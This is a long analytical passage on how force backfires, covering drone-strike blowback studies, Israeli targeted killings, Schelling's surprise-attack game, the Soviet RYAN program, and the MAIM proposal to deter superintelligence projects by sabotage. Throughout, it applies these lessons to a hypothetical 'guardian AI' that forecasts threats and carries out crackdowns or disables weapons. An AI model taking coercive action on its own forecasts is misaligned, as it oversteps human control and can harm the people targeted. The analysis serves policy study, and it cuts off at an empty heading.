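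Writers on counterterrorism now use "blowback" more loosely. In *Article Review 108*, Butt (2019) criticizes a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan for counting something as blowback only if the strikes create more terrorists than they remove. In North Waziristan, the Taliban tortured and killed tribal elders they suspected of spying for the CIA, which would not count by that standard. A more useful definition is new hostility or violence caused by an action meant to reduce it. By this definition, an action can cause some blowback and still do more good than harm.

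### Why force can backfire and why it can work

Revenge is the simplest mechanism. David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, quoted in Lawfare, argued that every civilian death in Pakistan alienated a family and brought the militants more recruits. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) reviews a related theory about safety. If a government's violence hits people at random, staying out of the fight offers no protection, while members of a militant group may at least know where the government will strike next.

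Force can also undermine a government's legitimacy. People who never knew a victim may decide that the state doesn't care whether it harms them, and stop telling the police about suspicious neighbors.

Militants sometimes want a crackdown to create new adversaries for the government. In a 2007 model by the political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, an extremist faction competes with a moderate one for popular support and attacks the government in the hope of provoking a crackdown. The crackdown can radicalize people by damaging the economy, which leaves them with less to lose by fighting, or by convincing them that the government is indifferent to their welfare. Provocation is a gamble because a restrained response can have the opposite effect. It would be much less risky if the extremists knew exactly what would trigger a guardian AI's crackdown.

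Displacing militants can make a failed policy look successful, even though it creates no new enemies. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) cites a letter in which Osama bin Laden advised al-Qaida members to move to Kunar, an Afghan province whose mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft. If they had all moved and kept attacking at the same rate, attacks in Pakistan would have fallen, but the total would not.

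Force can also reduce the threat of attacks. Militants who fear a strike avoid meetings, telephones and travel, which disrupts their plans. Killing or arresting leaders removes skills and contacts that their replacements may lack. Force also deters some people who could still attack but fear the consequences. *Assassinations*, a study of Israeli policy, points out that killing a terrorist damages the organization's capabilities but may increase its motivation, so theory alone cannot determine the net effect.

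### A simple model of removals and recruits

A simple model shows what the net effect depends on:

militants next month = militants now − removals + *r* × removals,

where *r* is the number of recruits that each removal brings in. Suppose there are 100 militants and the government removes 10 a month. If *r* is 0.5, five new recruits replace the ten, so there are 95 militants after one month and 50 after ten. If *r* is 1.5, there are 105 after one month and 150 after ten. The policy shrinks the group if *r* is below 1 and enlarges it if *r* is above 1.

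In both cases the government has removed 100 militants in ten months, so it can announce the same achievement. According to Johnston and Sarbahi, the American government claimed in late 2012 to have eliminated at least two-thirds of al-Qaida's top 30 leaders in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Nobody can work out *r* from that claim, because it only counts removals.

A delay in recruitment makes *r* even harder to estimate. Suppose *r* is 1.5 but recruits take three months to appear. The number of militants falls to 70 in the first three months, then grows by 5 a month, and passes 100 only in the tenth month. A researcher who studied only the first three months would conclude that the policy was working well.

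The model leaves out a lot. Kirchofer (2016), in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, objects that militants are not equally capable and that a larger group doesn't necessarily attack more. His example is the Palestinian group Hamas, which carried out far fewer attacks when he wrote than in the early 2000s, though it had no fewer fighters. The model is therefore better for tracking recruits and removals than for predicting violence.

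### Targeted killings and arrests in Israel

*What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel* (Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to three years of data from the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Suicide bombings became more frequent until March 2002, then declined steeply until the end of 2003. In the model, the rate of bombings depends on the "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. Nobody could count these people, so the researchers inferred recruitment from the bombings.

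They estimated that targeted killings of suspected terrorists brought in enough recruits to increase the rate of bombings, so *r* was above 1. Preventive arrests seemed to be the main reason for the later decline in bombings. To their surprise, recruitment rose with the deaths of suspected terrorists but not with the deaths of Palestinian civilians. If the simple revenge theory were right, civilian deaths should have mattered at least as much.

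*Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* applied a different family of models to monthly data from 2001 to 2003 and got the same result for arrests and killings. The paper adds only modest confirmation, because it covers the same conflict and nearly the same bombings. Israel may also have killed more suspects when it expected more attacks, in which case killings would come before bombings without causing them. *The Shape of Things to Come*, another study of the intifada, did find that Israel killed more Palestinians after fatal suicide attacks. It also found that killing Palestinian leaders had a short-term deterrent or incapacitating effect, which is hard to reconcile with an *r* above 1 unless the recruits took time to arrive.

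Kirchofer thinks these studies pay too little attention to what Hamas's leaders decided. He distinguishes between deterrence, which keeps a group from changing its behavior, and compellence, which makes it change. He argues that killings are too provocative to deter, but that they can compel a group that believes stopping its attacks will stop the killings.

In June 2003, Israel tried and failed to kill Abdel Aziz Rantissi, a political leader of Hamas. An Israeli general later said that Rantissi changed his mind overnight about a ceasefire, and Hamas carried out no attacks in July. In August, after a series of raids and reprisals, Israel killed Ismail Abu Shenab, a Hamas leader who had been negotiating to keep the ceasefire going, and violence rose rapidly. Targeting Hamas leaders seems to have had opposite effects within three months, though Kirchofer accepts that nobody can prove a causal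 link in such cases. He also reports that, in the research behind *Assassinations*, Israeli share prices fell on news of attempts to kill political leaders and rose when Israel targeted military leaders, which suggests that investors disagreed with him about targeting political leaders.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The CIA has carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, nearly all in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. No American troops were fighting openly there, so researchers can separate the effect of the strikes from that of other American operations, but they have reached opposite conclusions about what the strikes' effect was.

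Johnston and Sarbahi compared weeks with and without strikes in the seven districts of the tribal areas from January 2007 to September 2011, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected every district at once. The districts averaged 0.88 terrorist attacks a week overall, and 0.68 in weeks with a strike. Attacks also killed and injured fewer people in those weeks, and they found no sign that militants had moved their violence to neighboring areas.

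This comparison is fair only if the week of a strike is close to random. Johnston and Sarbahi make a reasonable case that it is, because clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's schedule can delay a strike by a week. But they could not show that the benefit lasted beyond the week of the strike, and they had no data on recruitment. Their results would look much the same if militants had stayed indoors for a few days and recruited more people the following month.

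For *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback*, Shah (2018) interviewed 167 adults from North Waziristan, where most of the strikes took place, about recruitment. He also used a Pakistani police survey of 500 detained terrorists. He found little or no evidence that strikes had a significant effect on recruitment. He considered political and economic grievances, repression by the Pakistani state, and militants who forced young men to join to be more important causes. In *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, Saeed and Spagat report that 71% of Shah's respondents said drone strikes did not create new militants and 8% said they did.

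Saeed and Spagat doubt that these respondents were typical. Many were elders, lawyers, reporters, officials or students, the kind of people the Taliban attacked, so they had more reason than most to welcome the strikes. Butt collects polls of the tribal areas as a whole, in which between 59% and 76% of people opposed the strikes. Shah suspects that fear of the militants influenced such answers, but as Butt replies, the same problem could affect any in-person interview, including Shah's own.

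A larger difficulty is that recruits are rare. North Waziristan had about 360,000 people at the 1998 census. If the strikes drove one resident in a thousand to join a militant group, there would be 360 recruits, but a random sample of 167 people would probably include none of them. Shah's respondents could also describe what they had seen happen to others, so the interviews are still good evidence against mass recruitment, though only weak evidence against recruitment on a small but dangerous scale.

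### Using the weather to isolate the effect

The effect of drone strikes on terrorism is hard to measure because the United States chooses when to strike. It may strike because it expects an attack, which would make strikes look harmful. It may also strike while militants are moving around to reorganize, when they are easy to hit but not ready to attack, which would make strikes look helpful. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, tried to avoid this problem by using wind. Drones are light and fly badly in strong gusts, so the United States carries out fewer strikes on windy days. If terrorist attacks also fall in the week after a windy day, and wind doesn't affect them in any other way, the reduction in strikes is the likely explanation.

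A study of the 420 US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016 concluded that they caused up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in the country in that period, with more than 3,000 deaths. The strikes also increased anti-American protests, online searches for radical Islamist material, and anger in a leading newspaper's articles about drones, although positive emotions in those articles increased too. This suggests that the strikes affected the wider public as well as the militants.

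An earlier version, Mahmood and Jetter's (2019) *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, shows how much the results depend on the method. An ordinary comparison of days with more and fewer strikes found no effect. The wind method gives more than four extra attacks per day over the week after each strike. That can't be literally right, because it comes to about 31 attacks per strike, or nearly 13,000 for all 420 strikes, and the whole country had only 11,461 terrorist attacks over those years. The paper's headline estimate, that strikes caused 16% of attacks, corresponds to about four attacks per strike in total.

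The wind method is prone to exaggerating the effect of strikes because wind changes the number of strikes only slightly. The calculation divides a small difference in attacks by an even smaller difference in strikes, so if wind affected attacks even slightly in some other way, the error would be magnified. Mahmood and Jetter checked for such an effect and found no significant link between wind and attacks on the same day. Their finding that strikes increase attacks is therefore more believable than their estimate of how much.

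Saeed and Spagat used clouds, rain and the closure of an air base to estimate how drone strikes affected suicide bombings. Clouds and rain block a drone's cameras and the lasers that guide its missiles. Pakistan shut the Shamsi base, from which many drones flew, in November 2011, after NATO forces accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. They counted only suicide bombings, anywhere in Pakistan, from July 2008 to the end of 2016. They estimate that each strike in North Waziristan led to about 0.4 suicide bombings within a week and 1.6 within four weeks, and that 27% to 33% of all suicide bombings in the period were reactions to strikes.

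An ordinary regression again found no effect, so this result also depends on the method. Much of its statistical strength comes from the base closure, which happened only once. Saeed and Spagat controlled for Pakistani military offensives, elections and differences between some of the years, but anything else that changed in Pakistan around the end of 2011, including public anger over the dead soldiers, could be mistaken for the effect of having fewer drones.

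### Killing leaders

Rigterink's study relies on luck in whether a strike killed its target, rather than on weather. Between 2004 and 2015, 45 drone strikes targeted people whom an independent Stanford project recognized as leaders of militant groups. Fifteen strikes killed the leader. The other 30 failed, usually because he had just left, had not yet arrived or was only wounded. Groups that lost a leader should therefore be otherwise similar to groups whose leader survived.

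In three of the six months after a successful strike, the group carried out 48% to 70% more attacks worldwide than after a miss. In the other three months, the difference was not statistically significant. The misses had no detectable effect.

The result depends on treating al-Qaida as one organization. Al-Qaida's central group carried out only 30 of the attacks in the data, while its branch in Iraq carried out 637 and its branch in the Arabian Peninsula 907. Rigterink defends this choice by arguing that leaders in Pakistan at least tried to control the branches. If most of the branches don't count as part of al-Qaida, the effect disappears.

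Rigterink attributes the extra attacks to leaders losing control of their men, rather than to revenge or recruitment. Leaders often want less violence than their followers because they have learned that killing civilians reduces support for the group. A new leader whose predecessor has just been killed is likely to avoid contact with his men, which leaves them freer to act as they like. Consistent with this, many of the extra attacks were against civilians, many went unclaimed, and groups were more likely to split or fight among themselves. Rigterink found no evidence that strikes with civilian deaths led to more attacks. In the simple model, killing a leader may increase the number of attacks per militant without changing the number of militants.

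### Why the studies disagree

The studies of violence do not all measure the same thing:

| Study | Attacks counted | Time covered | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | On civilians, in the tribal areas | The week of the strike | Weeks with and without strikes | Fewer |
| Mahmood and Jetter | All terrorism in Pakistan | The following days and weeks | Windier and calmer days | More |
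| Saeed and Spagat | Suicide bombings in Pakistan | One to four weeks | Good and bad flying weather, before and after the base closed | More |
| Rigterink | By 13 groups, worldwide | Six months | Leaders hit and missed | More, in some months |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A strike could keep militants quiet in one district for a week and lead to a bombing elsewhere a month later. Saeed and Spagat found that most of the reaction took place between 100 and 300 kilometers from North Waziristan, while Johnston and Sarbahi looked no further than 150 kilometers from each district. Distance can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Saeed and Spagat also found a small increase within 100 kilometers.

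The choice of comparison may matter even more. Saeed and Spagat describe a study by Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore, who concluded that the drone program as a whole greatly reduced violence in the tribal areas. Mir and Moore attributed 75% of the reduction to anticipation, because militants who expected strikes moved around less and trusted each other less. That fear is present on both windy and calm days, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. One more strike could therefore lead to more attacks even if the program as a whole reduced them. Rigterink's comparison leaves out the same effect, as well as any anger that a strike causes whether or not it hits its target.

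Whether the whole program benefited the United States is a separate question from how many attacks it provoked, and the answer depends on what the United States wanted. CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* argues that the strikes damaged al-Qaida and the Pakistani Taliban enough to protect the American homeland, but that restoring order in Pakistan also required a capable local government. A program could protect the homeland while Pakistanis suffered more bombings. *Were Drone Strikes Effective* (2022) notes that no one in the debate has claimed that drones could defeat al-Qaida strategically on their own.

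There is fairly good evidence that strikes reduced nearby violence for about a week. There is also substantial evidence that individual strikes led to more violence elsewhere or later, because three quite different methods support that conclusion, but estimates of the increase are very uncertain. None of these studies can show whether Pakistan would have been safer without any drones.

### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

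The results are equally mixed in wars with less precise weapons. The political scientist Jason Lyall studied Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, comparing villages the Russians shelled with similar ones they did not. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, although most theories predicted that indiscriminate violence like this would be highly counterproductive. Shelling that killed more people did not provoke more attacks.

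In Vietnam the result was the opposite. The American military used an algorithm to rate the security of South Vietnamese hamlets, and the ratings influenced where it bombed. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets just above and just below the cutoffs between ratings, much as Perdomo and colleagues compared students in Wisconsin. Hamlets just below a cutoff were no more hostile to begin with, but the military bombed them more. Mahmood and Jetter report that bombing reduced civic engagement and increased support for the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

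Of these cases, the Vietnamese one most closely resembles a guardian AI. A computer rated how dangerous each place was, the military used the ratings to decide where to bomb, and the bombing made those places more dangerous. A poor rating was therefore partly self-fulfilling, and a later inspection would have found many insurgents and seemed to confirm it.

The difference between the two wars may come from what the researchers measured. A shelled village can produce fewer attacks because its fighters are dead or its people have fled, even if everyone who remains hates the army. Support for the insurgents may be a better guide to the longer term. According to Johnston and Sarbahi, Lyall himself found more insurgent attacks after air strikes in Afghanistan, so he doesn't seem to think the Chechen result holds everywhere.

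### What makes an intervention backfire

There is some evidence that more precise counterterrorism creates fewer new adversaries. During the second intifada, Israel demolished some Palestinian houses selectively and others indiscriminately. Reichman University's *When Deterrence Backfires* reports that the indiscriminate demolitions radicalized Palestinians and led to more terrorist attacks, and recommends more targeted measures.

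But strikes that kill the intended person can still create new adversaries. In the analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, it was the deaths of suspected terrorists that were associated with new recruitment. Rigterink's study compared strikes that hit their targets with strikes that missed, and found that the hits increased attacks. American strikes in Pakistan also became much more precise, with civilian deaths per strike falling from at least 2.4 under President Bush to fewer than 0.5 under President Obama, according to figures in Saeed and Spagat. They still found a large reaction, even though most of the strikes they studied came from the later period.

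There are strong moral reasons to avoid harming civilians whatever the effect on recruitment, but the studies don't show that militant recruitment simply rises with civilian deaths. One reason may be that people react to what they believe about a strike, which can differ widely from the facts.

Visibility therefore matters, though in a complicated way. The Monkey Cage's *Does U.S. drone warfare in countries like Pakistan really cause blowback* (2018) argues that populations form widely different factual beliefs about what is happening in a conflict zone. Supporters of the strikes in the tribal areas told a researcher writing for War on the Rocks that some strikes had killed civilians but most had killed only militants. A 2011 survey that Shah cites in Dawn found that support within the tribal areas was highest in North Waziristan, where most of the missiles landed. In a 2014 national poll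 that did not cover the tribal areas, 66% of Pakistanis disapproved of the strikes and 3% approved. If people further away had a worse impression of the strikes, that might help explain why most of the suicide bombings happened at a distance from them.

Keeping an operation secret does not solve this problem. Rigterink notes that militants often seal off the site of a strike so that nobody can check who died, and that al-Qaida's propaganda presents the victims as mainly civilians. The American government did not officially acknowledge the program until 2012, so it struggled to contradict such claims. A guardian that acted in secret would have the same difficulty. If it acted openly and let independent investigators see whom it had targeted and why, people would at least have more than rumor to react to.

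The method of removal may matter as much as the choice of target. Arrests did better than killings in Israel. They also allow a court to release someone arrested by mistake, and a prisoner can provide information. But police can usually make arrests only where a government already has some control, so some of the success of arrests may be due to the place rather than the method. Kirchofer's account of Hamas suggests that people must also be able to make the interventions stop by giving up violence. A guardian that arrested people for what it expected them to do, regardless of what they had done, would not give them that choice.

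### How blowback makes the forecast look right

Suppose a guardian forecasts that a movement of 100 militants will grow to 150 in ten months. The movement would have stayed at 100 if left alone. The guardian removes 10 militants a month, each removal brings in 1.5 recruits, and after ten months there are 150. The forecast looks right, and the crackdown looks sensible but too small. Like the earlier group, this one has two correct forecasts, but here the violent outcome also becomes an argument for more force.

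Officials who see the movement growing by 5 a month will probably want to remove more people. Whether they should depends on something that the count of militants does not reveal:

| | Growth without any action | Recruits per removal | Growth with 10 removals | Growth with 20 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action backfires | 0 a month | 1.5 | 5 a month | 10 a month |
| Action works | 10 a month | 0.5 | 5 a month | 0 a month |

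With 10 removals a month, the two movements are indistinguishable. Doubling the removals would stop one of them from growing and make the other grow twice as fast.

More data of the same kind would not help the guardian decide. Using ordinary regressions, Mahmood and Jetter and Saeed and Spagat found that strikes had no effect, although both pairs of researchers think the true effect was large. A guardian's own records would have a similar bias, because it would act most often when it already expected trouble. But while outside researchers had to guess why the CIA struck on a particular day, a guardian's builders could make it record its reasons each time it acted. Auditors could then compare cases in which those reasons were equally strong but the guardian acted in only some of them.

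Without such a comparison, officials can easily misread even a clear warning. If they double the removals and the movement's growth rises from 5 to 10 a month, the most likely explanation may be that the removals are causing the increase. But officials who trust the original forecast could instead conclude that the movement was more dangerous than anyone had thought, and double the removals again.

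## How fear of an attack can cause one

People who join a militant group after a drone strike are reacting to harm already done. Two sides can also go to war before either has harmed the other, because each expects the other to attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so. Schelling asked whether two rational players could end up attacking each other this way in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

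### A game in which an alarm starts a war

Suppose two countries each decide whether to strike or hold back, with these results for the country that is choosing:

| | The other holds back | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Strike** | −4 | −6 |

Neither country wants a war, since even a successful surprise attack would leave it worse off than peace. A country that thinks the other will strike with probability *p* has an expected payoff of −10*p* if it holds back and −4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or −4 − 2*p*, if it strikes. Striking is therefore better if *p* is above 0.5.

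Suppose each government thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the other will strike. Holding back then has an expected value of −4 and striking −4.8, so both hold back. If an alarm, perhaps a false one, raises both estimates to 0.55, the expected values become −5.5 for holding back and −5.1 for striking. Both governments therefore strike, and each loses 6, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

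The forecast of 0.4 kept the peace but was too high, because nobody was going to strike. The forecast of 0.55 made war certain, so it was too low. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both have been correct, which is the same problem as in the case of the group that would be enraged by arrests.

The threshold is 0.5 because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Striking a country that would have held back is 4 points worse than peace, and holding back against a country that attacks is 4 points worse than striking. If some of a country's missiles could survive a surprise attack, so that being caught unprepared meant a loss of 7 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 0.8.

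Schelling (1980) points out that a country can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying for the enemy's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. A guardian AI that could disable a country's weapons without warning would instead give that country a reason to use them early.

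### When fears multiply

Schelling wanted to know whether a small initial chance of attack would grow as each side worried about the other's worries. It doesn't if both sides are calculating and know the odds. Suppose each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking for some irrational reason. In the game above, that isn't enough to make the other side strike, and both know it, so neither has reason to fear more than the original 0.2 chance. If one side's chance is slightly above 0.5, that alone makes the other strike at once, without any further layers of suspicion.

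Fear builds up if people become more likely to shoot as they get more nervous, because each can see the other's nervousness. It can also build up between governments that decide by vote, if more members favor attacking as the danger grows.

For a forecaster, Schelling's most important case is an imperfect warning system, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that becomes more worried will act on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to attack on a false alarm. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival has reason to act on weaker evidence too.

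For example, suppose each government's chance of attacking is 0.05 plus half the other's chance. Starting from 0.05, both chances rise to 0.075, then 0.0875, and eventually settle at 0.1. If each government added nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both chances would settle at 0.5, ten times the starting chance. Both governments could be behaving sensibly at every step, given the danger they face.

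### A small chance of a hostile rival

Schelling's calculating players know how likely the other is to attack without provocation, but governments often don't know how close their rivals are to acting. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that this uncertainty can lead to an arms race. In its model, two countries choose whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every government would prefer that neither did, but would arm if it expected its rival to. There is a small chance that a government is hostile and will arm whatever its rival does. Under some conditions, both countries are certain to arm in the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone).

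Fear of an attack can lead every government to arm even when few are hostile. Suppose 5% of governments are hostile and will arm regardless. Another 5% will arm if there is at least a 5% chance that their rival will, another 5% if the chance is at least 10%, and so on up to 95%. The hostile governments alone make the chance 5%, so those with a 5% threshold arm too. That raises the chance to 10%, which is enough for the next 5%, and eventually every government arms. But if the governments with a 10% threshold had needed 15% instead, only 10% of governments would have armed.

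Baliga and Sjöström also find that if hostile governments are rare enough and governments can talk to each other, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. This is surprising, because a hostile government can lie without penalty.

In the example, suppose that governments with thresholds of 5% and 10% admit they are close to arming, while all the rest, including the hostile ones, say they are calm. Hostile governments make up 5% of the total and 90% say they are calm, so the chance that a government saying this is hostile is about 6%. The most nervous government still claiming to be calm has a threshold of 15%, so two governments that both say they are calm can leave each other alone. This works because the governments that would have passed the fear on have identified themselves. The theorem shows only that such an equilibrium exists. Governments could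 also ignore what they hear from each other, and then talking would not help.

### RYAN

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union ran a large program to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what is publicly known about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government released in 2015.

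According to the review, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model in 1979 to compare the two superpowers. It contained 40,000 weighted items, based on what the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War, and about 200 employees fed it new data. The model set the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and that 40 was a critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

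The score measured Soviet weakness rather than American plans. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore look like a greater danger of war, even if American plans had not changed. The review mentions a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, which would have made the forecast of war self-fulfilling. But it found no evidence connecting the model to any military plan, and says that the model's influence on Soviet leaders is unclear.

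RYAN also relied on intelligence officers abroad. From 1981, the KGB told them to look for signs of an attack, and its lists of these signs grew to include activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and blood donor campaigns. In February 1983, it ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to a CIA monograph (1997), the KGB neglected its usual standards in collecting this intelligence, and memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the program.

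The political officers at the KGB's London station who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. In March 1984 the station learned about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

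The Advisory Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle". Worried leaders asked for more signs of war, officers found more, and the reports made the leaders more worried. The officers didn't have to invent anything, because a station ordered to look for blood drives will find some whether or not anybody is planning a war. Moscow would have learned more by asking how often such things happened in an ordinary year.

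The alarm faded in late 1984. The review suggests several reasons, including changes in the Soviet leadership and the absence of the attack Moscow had expected for more than two years. When the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend answered with "a strong Russian expletive". The Soviet Union could discover its mistake only because it waited, since if it had struck first, the war would have seemed to confirm the forecast.

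### How dangerous was Able Archer?

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practice the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Advisory Board believed that some Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, crews moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter, and the Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. The Board concluded that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", but conceded that the depth of Soviet concern is hard to gauge. The National Security Archive, a research group that fought for 12 years to get the Board's review released, considers the review the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real.

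The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argues that the story of a near-war depends largely on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram about the exercise, but nobody has found it in the archives. Using East German and Czechoslovak records, Miles shows that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance. The Soviet leadership's next two meetings were mainly about domestic matters. By his account, the Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. Moscow would have been unlikely to end it then if it feared a real attack. The American review dates the end of the alert to November 11.

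Miles also disputes the importance of RYAN. He describes it as a research project in 1983, with officials still arguing over which signs to include. They did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the main decisions about the project had not yet been made. Miles's account is hard to reconcile with the American one, in which the model had been in use since 1979 and the leadership received monthly reports from it.

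Miles has the better evidence on Able Archer itself, because he uses documents from the Soviet side, whose fears are in question. But the KGB's own archives remain mostly closed, and former Soviet officials may not want to admit that they nearly panicked. Gordievsky is also an important source for the cycle of alarming reports, but there Miles accepts that intelligence officers passed on all kinds of unsubstantiated rumors. The clearest examples from London date from March 1984, so those reports could not have caused any panic the previous November.

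The Advisory Board was at least as worried about American forecasting. In 1984, American intelligence stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The Board thought analysts should instead have set out several explanations and rated each on how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. A reassuring forecast could be self-defeating, because if Washington wrongly decided that Moscow was not afraid, it might hold exercises that made Moscow more likely to attack.

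During Able Archer, the American air force intelligence officer Leonard Perroots noticed that Soviet forces were on alert and recommended against raising American readiness. The Board calls this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he did not know how worried the Soviets might be. If American forces had matched the Soviet alert, each side would have had stronger evidence that the other was preparing for war.

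### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

Similar arguments now appear in debates about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate others through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to bombing data centers. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking such dominance, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

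One objection is that the threat of sabotage near success would push governments to hide their AI projects' progress, or to rush to finish before anyone can react. Their rivals would then know less and have less time to decide. The rivals might also think that waiting too long would be disastrous. In the game above, if failing to act in time left a player 16 points worse off than acting, instead of 4, while acting by mistake still left it 4 points worse off, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. A fairly weak suspicion would then justify an attack.

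Hendrycks and his coauthors answer that MAIM already describes the situation, because states have both the motive and the means to sabotage each other's projects. They therefore think governments should try to make the standoff more stable, for example by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centers away from cities. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments could simply avoid such a standoff. It answers the objection about hiding and hurrying less convincingly, because a threat that already exists can still cause both.

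Later criticism has focused on how well rivals can monitor each other. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to track each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can detect large data centers but not better algorithms. States could compensate by acting on earlier and weaker signs, but they would then sabotage more projects that were never close to superintelligence, much as Schelling's nervous governments would launch more attacks in response to false alarms caused by seagulls.

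## How responding to a forecast can remove the information in it

A guardian AI that could not observe a rival's algorithms or a hidden laboratory might consult people who know more, such as professional forecasters, or use a *prediction market*, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Market prices can be very informative. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites evidence that the price of orange juice futures predicts the weather better than the US National Weather Service. No one can use that forecast to prevent a frost. But if a guardian acted on a market's forecast of an attack, traders would have to predict the guardian's response as well as the attackers' actions, and their prices might no longer show how dangerous the attackers were.

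### A central bank that follows other people's forecasts

This problem arose in monetary policy when some economists proposed that a central bank should adjust its policy until private forecasts of inflation matched its target. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that following this rule strictly is typically inconsistent with any *rational expectations equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, forecasters are right on average given the bank's policy, and the bank does what it intended given their forecasts.

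Forecasters predict inflation as it will be after the central bank has responded. If the bank always cancels any deviation from its target, the correct forecast is always the target. That forecast never changes, so the bank can't use it to tell which deviations it needs to cancel.

Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, gives a simple model. Suppose the target is zero and, apart from luck,

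inflation = pressure − tightening.

The forecaster can see the pressure, but the bank sees only the forecast. Say the pressure is 4 points. While the bank ignores forecasts, the forecaster predicts 4. The bank notices that forecasts equal the pressure, so it starts to tighten by one point for each point of forecast inflation. The correct forecast is now 2, because the bank will tighten by 2 and leave inflation at 2. But a forecast of 2 now indicates a pressure of 4, so the bank should tighten by two points for each point of forecast. The correct forecast then falls to 1.33, and the bank should tighten by three points for each point of forecast.

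The bank and the forecasters never stop adjusting to each other. If the bank tightens by λ points for each point of forecast, the correct forecast is the pressure divided by 1 + λ, so the bank should have tightened by 1 + λ points per point of forecast instead. Unlike in the running example, a correct forecast exists for every rule the bank might adopt, but once forecasters have adapted to a rule, the bank always wants a different one.

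The bank can get close to its target by responding very strongly to the forecast. If it tightens by 99 points for each point of forecast, the forecaster correctly predicts inflation of 0.04. But if the forecaster mistakenly predicted 0.14, the bank would tighten by almost 14 points when 4 were needed. Woodford remarks that this gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

Bernanke and Woodford conclude that a central bank needs its own explicit model of the economy. Private forecasters can still contribute to it. Woolsey (2011) explains in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* that the bank could ask them about the shocks hitting the economy and put their answers into its model. In the example, it would ask for the pressure instead of the inflation rate, and the pressure is 4 whatever the bank does.

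Woolsey objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume there is one true model that all the forecasters know. Nobody knows it, so he wants the bank to combine its own forecast with private ones. His objection is a good reason for a central bank to be modest about its model, but it doesn't make private inflation forecasts safe to follow, because forecasters who disagree about the economy will still all try to allow for what the bank will do.

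### The rescued firm

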